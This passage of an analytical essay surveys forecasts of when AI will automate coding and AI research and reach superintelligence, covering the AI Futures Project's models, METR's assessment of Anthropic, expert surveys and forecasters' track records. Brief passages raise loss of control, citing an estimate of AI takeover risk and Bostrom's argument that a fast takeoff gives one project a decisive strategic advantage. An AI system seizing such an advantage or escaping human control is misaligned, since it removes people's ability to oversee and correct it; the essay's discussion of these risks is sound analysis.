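| All continue, but algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 times | about 5.8 million times |

The last case uses a newer estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues also cite. Doubling that factor alone raises the five-year total 32-fold. The case without spending growth is probably too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and they would have fewer new chips to run them on.

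Better algorithms may matter more than bigger training runs. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. This makes progress harder to forecast, because outsiders can count data centres but can't see a company's algorithms.

### Where to put the finishing line

Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence needs, or how abilities grow as effective compute increases. If each new ability took ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would produce one new ability a year. If abilities grew in proportion to effective compute, they would also grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the actual relationship could be anywhere between these two.

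Earlier forecasters used the human brain as a guide. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system like the brain. Its median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Davidson's later model, which included AI's help with AI research, gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

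A cruder method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In late 2025 the leading companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

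The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model relies mainly on how well AI performs. Its inputs include the leading company's computing power and research staff, and estimates of how quickly these produce better software. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a spread of dates. Some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

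### When AI can do all the coding

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the December 2025 version, an AI reaches this milestone when its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, is long enough. As a simplified example, suppose the horizon is now one hour and an AC needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings away, so at four months per doubling, the AC would arrive in 44 months.

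The AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get faster. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the AC arrives after 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon makes sense because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have one. The trend should therefore bend upwards eventually, but this argument doesn't establish when.

The dates depend heavily on this choice. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, found that assuming steady doublings would delay the forecast date for the AC by five years, to 2034. Thomas Kwa found that changing only the number that controls the bend in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

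The horizon is also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. By then the forecasters had already added two other ways to place the AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced estimates from company revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift because it is clearer what level would correspond to full automation. In its simplest form, the calculation is

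$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the time until the AC arrives, $U_0$ is today's uplift, and $U_{AC}$ is the uplift an AC would provide. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the formula uses the excess over 1, which doubles every $d$ months. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the AC. With these values, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC's arrival in May 2028.

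The table changes only the present uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR experiment | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of that range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, and staff surveys are probably too high, so neither extreme is likely. But uncertainty about how much AI helps today is enough to move the forecast date by a year or more.

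Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same person chose the numbers for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

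### From coding to superintelligence

Once AI writes all the code, chips for experiments become the main constraint, so a company has to learn more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, meaning the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and draw the right lessons from them. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, assumes the best researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher.

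An AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when its research taste matches the best human researcher's. How long this takes after the AC depends on how good the AI's taste already is, how quickly it improves with effective compute, and how much faster research goes once coding is automated.

After SAR, better taste speeds up research, but each further improvement is harder to find. In the median simulation of December 2025, the second effect is stronger. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years in the median case and 19 months at the 70% rate. Growing computing power would shorten the 13 years.

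The model then converts skill at AI research into general ability to estimate when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence arrive. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion very rough. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would speed up AI progress, and any shortage of data, which would probably slow it. In August 2026 the forecasters added the time needed to train a new AI system before a software improvement takes effect, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

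### Nineteen months of revisions

The same group has published forecasts since April 2025, when *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent. The group chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their median dates were later, as can happen when a forecast has a long tail of later years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander gives Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion as 2028 and places other members' medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, since a vaguer one would be more likely to come true but less useful.

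| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About two of the five years came from smaller predicted speed-ups from AI while people still do part of the coding. The earlier model left out the growing difficulty of software research and had a bug that exaggerated AI's early help. The rest came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the chips that experiments need, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend.

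Kokotajlo thought at the time that benchmark progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and they couldn't keep doing so once it used most of their training compute. But the trend stayed fast. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the measure means. After being impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the horizon required for an AC from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the AC forward by about six months.

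The August medians were very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive until after October 2070. From August on, the forecasts also assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible.

The largest revision came in November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland now expects SAR at least two years before the date he gave in August for AC, an easier milestone.

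### The methods of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues describe METR's report as the biggest influence on their new forecast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

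| Method | Main assumption | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and further automation adds to this | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on a capability index | Each point adds more uplift than the last, at a steadily rising rate | July or December 2027 |
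| Davidson's simple model | Better software can sustain the feedback loop without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | The share of research tasks that AI handles keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that staff report | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model reuses the August simulations. The forecasters kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at when SAR arrived in them. In the median run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

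It is hard to say whether AI's research taste was as good as the filtered runs assume. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equalled expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Claude Mythos 5 showed poor judgement on METR's more open-ended research task. If AI's taste was weaker than assumed, February 2027 is too early. The date also moves later when the forecasters keep only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May, because the speed-up grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the filtered runs.

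### Why the August model was surprised

Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the fastest, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The model's starting values explain much of this low probability. Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2 in August, and if the excess over 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 2.5 in November. But in the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires researchers to work as though they were four to six times as fast at everything, not just coding.

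So either AI was helping researchers far more than the forecasters had believed, or the same help produced more progress than their model allowed, or METR's figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. If METR is right, the December 2025 correction went too far. It fixed real mistakes, but METR's estimate contradicts the assumption that added the most time, which was that AI would provide only modest help before it could do all the coding.

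Someone who fully trusted the August model would start with a 4% chance of a speed-up this large. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, that probability would rise to about 29%. Filtering the simulations instead treats the speed-up as certain. An update to more than 29% is reasonable, because the forecasters never fully trusted their model and staff reports had already suggested faster progress. But the February date assumes that METR's estimate is exactly right, so it shouldn't be read as an overall forecast.

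### How much weight the dates can bear

Most of the November methods gave dates within about a year of each other, but they are far from independent. The filtered model uses METR's estimate directly, while the estimates from labour uplift and automation levels rely on what Anthropic or its staff reported. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

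Forecasts also depend on whether the recent acceleration will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits different curves to past results and checks how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line since 2023. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, fit these three best, and reasoning models seem to have caused the change. This supports a faster pace, but not one that keeps increasing. Of the November methods, the research-taste estimate requires only the faster pace, so its date of July to September 2027 is less fragile than the filtered model's, though it still assumes that research taste will improve in line with the benchmarks.

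Kwa's model is a useful check because it uses no time horizons and assumes that AI never does quite all of the research. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time. The share of research tasks that AI can do, $f$, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

$E$ is effective compute, $E_{50}$ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ describes how quickly automation increases with effective compute. When AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks, people do the rest, so AI multiplies their labour by $1/(1-f)$. This is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%.

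Kwa considered values of $1/v$ from 1.5 to 4.2. At the low end, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute, or three years of tenfold annual growth. At the high end, it takes about 240 million times as much, or more than eight years. In the full model, automation itself speeds up growth, which shortens both periods. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. Kwa wrote this in February, before the METR report, after about 15 hours' work and with educated guesses for the parameters. AI did so little research before 2025 that testing the model against the past wasn't feasible, so there is very little historical evidence for the central mechanism in these models.

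Mowshowitz accepts the same evidence but is more cautious, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting, but also thinks that many of the November revisions should have come months earlier, given what the companies were already saying about their own pace. Mowshowitz disagrees only slightly with the AI Futures Project, since both regard SAR in 2027 as a serious possibility.

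Naam is more sceptical because he thinks the forecasts don't match AI's performance in real work. His comparison implies that at the start of September, the longest real research tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability were ones that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks gave nearly 27 hours. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and an agent can save researchers time without being 80% reliable. But if AI still fails at most long research tasks in 2027, SAR will not arrive that year, however high the capability index is.

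The forecasts for TED-AI also depend on skill at AI research turning quickly into skill at everything else. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. If SAR has to come first, the forecaster is assuming that when SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI follows that same year about 70% of the time. In Lifland's simulations of December 2025, only 26% went from AC to superintelligence in under a year, though that is a bigger step than going from SAR to TED-AI.

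Kokotajlo has named learning on the job and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods, and expects that AI researchers would soon overcome them. They might, but no superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists, so nobody can measure how long that would take. The time horizons, uplift surveys and research-taste tests behind the models also provide almost no evidence about how quickly AI would surpass the best lawyers, managers or doctors.

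## Expert forecasts and their record

Surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people, so they depend less on one group's judgement than the AI Futures Project's forecasts do. Their best-known median dates for AI that outperforms people in most work are around mid-century. In November 2026, however, several prominent forecasters gave substantial odds of superintelligence within one to three years. The gap comes partly from the wording and timing of the questions and partly from disagreement about how AI will develop.

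### The panel of spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The organisers also survey members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This bar is much higher than a typical person's ability, but a system could meet it without being superintelligent, because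 the best people in each occupation might still do better.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median estimates were 80% and 2050 among experts, and 80% and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' dates by their 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

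| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The technology may also arrive somewhat earlier than these dates, because a company could use such a system privately before selling it, and the panel would then need time to agree.

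The panel answered about six months before METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The next wave ran from 19 May to 10 June. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), that wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, and didn't produce a new date for AGI.

One of the spring forecasts was nearly reached while the survey was still open. On 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon of any AI was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the expected gain had occurred within three weeks.

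Panelists' broader expectations had changed slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. That is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table, perhaps because the table's figure is a median, which a minority with very high expectations affects much less than an average. Some experts may also think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

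### Insiders, officials and the public

People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders do. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares August surveys of the company's staff and of US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. Staff know more about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. The milestone is also narrow, because a system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do many other tasks, such as organising an event.

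In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing it. Their signatures are evidence of concern but not of a particular probability, since someone who thought the chance was only 10% might also sign.

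National security professionals seem to share the insiders' expectations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them in 2026, including current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expect "AGI-like" systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. That is decades earlier than the LEAP medians, but "AGI-like" is much vaguer than LEAP's definition, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects different expectations about AI. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything when looking ahead to 2035 and considered future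 AI capabilities highly uncertain.

### All tasks or all occupations

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from the research group AI Impacts, which asked nearly the same survey questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The October 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their combined forecast that, if science continues undisrupted, unaided machines have a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked instead about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116.

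An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date forecast for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. Respondents may have thought of it that way, but the question was whether occupations *could* be automated, not whether employers would automate them. More probably, respondents pictured nurses, judges and builders when asked about occupations, and work a computer could do at a desk when asked about tasks.

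The two wordings gave medians of 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2022, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. Both medians moved much earlier in a single year, which suggests that researchers were responding to real progress. But anyone who cites 2047 as the experts' view could also cite 2116 from the same survey. When two surveys with different wordings give dates a few decades apart, their respondents may not disagree.

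The statistical method also affects the dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose the highest probability a respondent gives is 25%, for success within 50 years. The date at which the probability reaches 50% then depends on the analysts' assumptions, not on an answer the respondent gave. It is 100 years away if the probability keeps growing in a straight line, and about 120 years away if the chance of success is the same in every year until it happens.

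Even a careful survey's results can be misreported. LEAP once asked its panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. After critics pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was changed to give the result in the question's own wording. The expected share of the panel and the probability can differ widely. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while believing that the chance of rapid progress is zero.

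The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check can't detect researchers who declined because they reject the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one such researcher, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined because some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at everything, which he said not every AI researcher accepts. If many sceptics did the same, the published dates are earlier than the field as a whole expects.

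Long-range forecasts are only useful alongside their record, which is not very reassuring. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom trace expert polls on AI timelines back to the 1970s, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about machines with adult human intelligence. A later survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, now well over a decade old, gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave the same year for a more demanding milestone, after more progress than almost anyone had predicted.

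### Individual forecasts in November 2026

Unlike a median forecast, an individual's forecast can come with an explanation of what it means. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development continues without slowing (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted both conversations, has also argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon.

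| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

In the introduction, Patel describes Christiano's superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano described it as systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That is close to what most researchers mean by superintelligence, with loss of control as a consequence.

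Most of the apparent difference between Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts comes from the different lengths of time they cover. If the chance of superintelligence were one in three in each year until it arrived, it would be about 56% over two years, in line with Kokotajlo's figure, though Christiano might not expect the chance to stay constant. Both also assume that AI companies don't slow down substantially. Someone who expected governments to intervene could accept their technical views and still give a much lower probability.

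Kokotajlo and Erdil gave different probabilities for the same event. Erdil traced the difference to their views on a software-only singularity, in which better AI keeps speeding up AI research for a long time without more chips or new outside data. Erdil put the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not. Nobody has measured the quantities in Forethought's model that would settle their disagreement.

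This disagreement alone could account for the whole gap between them. Suppose both gave a 75% chance that AI would automate AI research soon enough. If Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance that progress would then accelerate enough to produce superintelligence by 2029, his overall forecast would be about 53%. If Erdil gave that acceleration a 25% chance, his would be about 19%.

Other forecasters have been closer to Erdil on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would be compressed into two, a threefold increase in pace. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR has since estimated a roughly twofold increase at one company, which would fit six years of progress into three.

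Erdil's date of 2040 for full automation is compatible with a 20% chance of superintelligence before 2029, because it describes a different event. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so it also depends on robots. Although Erdil was the more cautious of the two, 2040 is ten years earlier than the date LEAP's median expert gave for AI that outperforms strong professionals at desk work. Different definitions can't explain that gap, because Erdil expects what looks like the harder milestone to come sooner.

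Researchers who expect superintelligence much later, or never, seldom give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections show why, since they don't translate into a date that can be compared with Kokotajlo's. They argue that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, which is an objection to the definition. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, which researchers could test. If that prediction is right, AI could surpass people at most work and still never surpass them at everything, so Narayanan and Kapoor might answer "never" to the AI Impacts question about all tasks while expecting a great deal of automation.

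FutureSearch tried to get round this problem in June 2026 by comparing named forecasters under one definition: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledged that the definition did not quite fit some of their forecasts, so changes in one person's forecast over time are more trustworthy than comparisons between two people.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

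In the past few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters predicted long-term risks and nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had an answer. The institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both had underestimated AI progress.

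In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd extended the comparison to October 2026, examining 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

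| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

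Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but most other panelists' were even lower. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will next reach 8%, not 6%. He corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025 and became more accurate.

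The forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids.

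Unusually, *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. An event that the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would happen in about May 2028 at 65% of the forecast pace, or about December 2027 at 75%.

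Todd estimates that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, a good result for a story that ran faster than its writers' median forecasts. Individual predictions varied widely, however. The scenario predicted a mid-2025 score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. By September 2026, the scenario's largest company had annual revenue running at $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

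### Who chose the questions

The people who graded these forecasts had often helped make them. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and the result depended on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave 58–66% of the forecast pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median prediction gave 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which suggests they weren't trying to flatter themselves. A grader can also choose which forecast to compare against. Growth in the time horizon can count as a success against a central run of their April 2025 model (1.04 times the predicted pace) or as a clear miss against the curve they had published, which contained an error (0.66 times).

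Forecasters can be compared more fairly when they all answer the same questions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 413 people entered a forecasting competition about AI in 2025, and three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st. This counts only staff who agreed to be named, so colleagues with poor scores may have been left out. Kokotajlo, who finished 41st, was 8th among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI's o3 model appeared. The staff accurately predicted results on a cybersecurity test where AI improved faster than most people expected, but their worst errors came from overestimating progress on other tests.

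That competition also complicates Todd's conclusion. Its entrants predicted that the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. They also underestimated revenue by about half. Someone who looked only at coding tests from 2025 could have concluded that forecasters overestimate AI progress. Todd uses broader evidence, but his examples aren't independent. FrontierMath scores, programming test scores and time horizons all rose faster than expected for some of the same reasons, so he counts one surprise about the pace of AI as several separate errors.

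The questions also favour things that are easy to score. An organiser needs a number that somebody will publish by a certain date, which suits mathematics tests and company revenue but not the ability to manage a team or learn a job over several months. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. People who badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics were therefore right about the economy, and broad superhuman ability would involve both.

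### From benchmarks to superintelligence

How accurately forecasters predict benchmark results still has some bearing on their forecasts of superintelligence. Many derive their dates partly from benchmark trends, so a forecaster who keeps underestimating those trends will probably give too late a date for superintelligence. The wrong forecasts about mathematics also count against any argument that relied on AI being unable to produce new ideas in that field.

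It is much harder to say how large a correction the record justifies. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later, but AI came close in about 13 months. Suppose LEAP's median expert is making the same kind of mistake about AGI. If the forecast is too late by the same number of years, the date moves from 2050 to about 2046. If AGI instead takes the same fraction of the expected time, which is less than a quarter, the date moves to about 2031. Past benchmark forecasts can't show which correction is right, and mathematics may be a poor guide to either because AI has improved especially fast where computers can check the answers.

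A good forecasting record also doesn't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Two people could predict every benchmark of 2025 equally well and still disagree about whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does most of it. No past forecast tests that, because no AI company has yet fully automated its research. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take seriously his view of ordinary progress over the next year or two, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast AI would go from being superhuman at research to being superhuman at law or management.

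In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of the date, quotes the main requirement for powerful AI, which is intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI has reached a comparable level in mathematics, but in METR's November tests it couldn't design a single useful new evaluation. If Todd's rule for company leaders held over longer periods, Anthropic's forecast of about 22 months would take 22 to 66 months to come true, putting powerful AI between early 2027 and late 2030.

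## Whether one system would pull ahead of the others

Forecast dates for superintelligence usually refer to the first system that reaches it. Several companies are trying to build one, and the gaps between their best models have mostly been a matter of months. The first company to succeed might use its lead to stop the others, or they might catch up before it could. The outcome depends largely on how much capability grows during that lead and how much the developers learn from each other.

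### A short race with one winner

Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". If it took only days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started. That project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, since its only rivals would be people and much weaker machines.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the leading project may win "even if the takeoff is not fast". He expects progress to accelerate after a crossover point, when the AI starts to contribute most of the improvement. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes his example of two projects that each need nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months earlier, it finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

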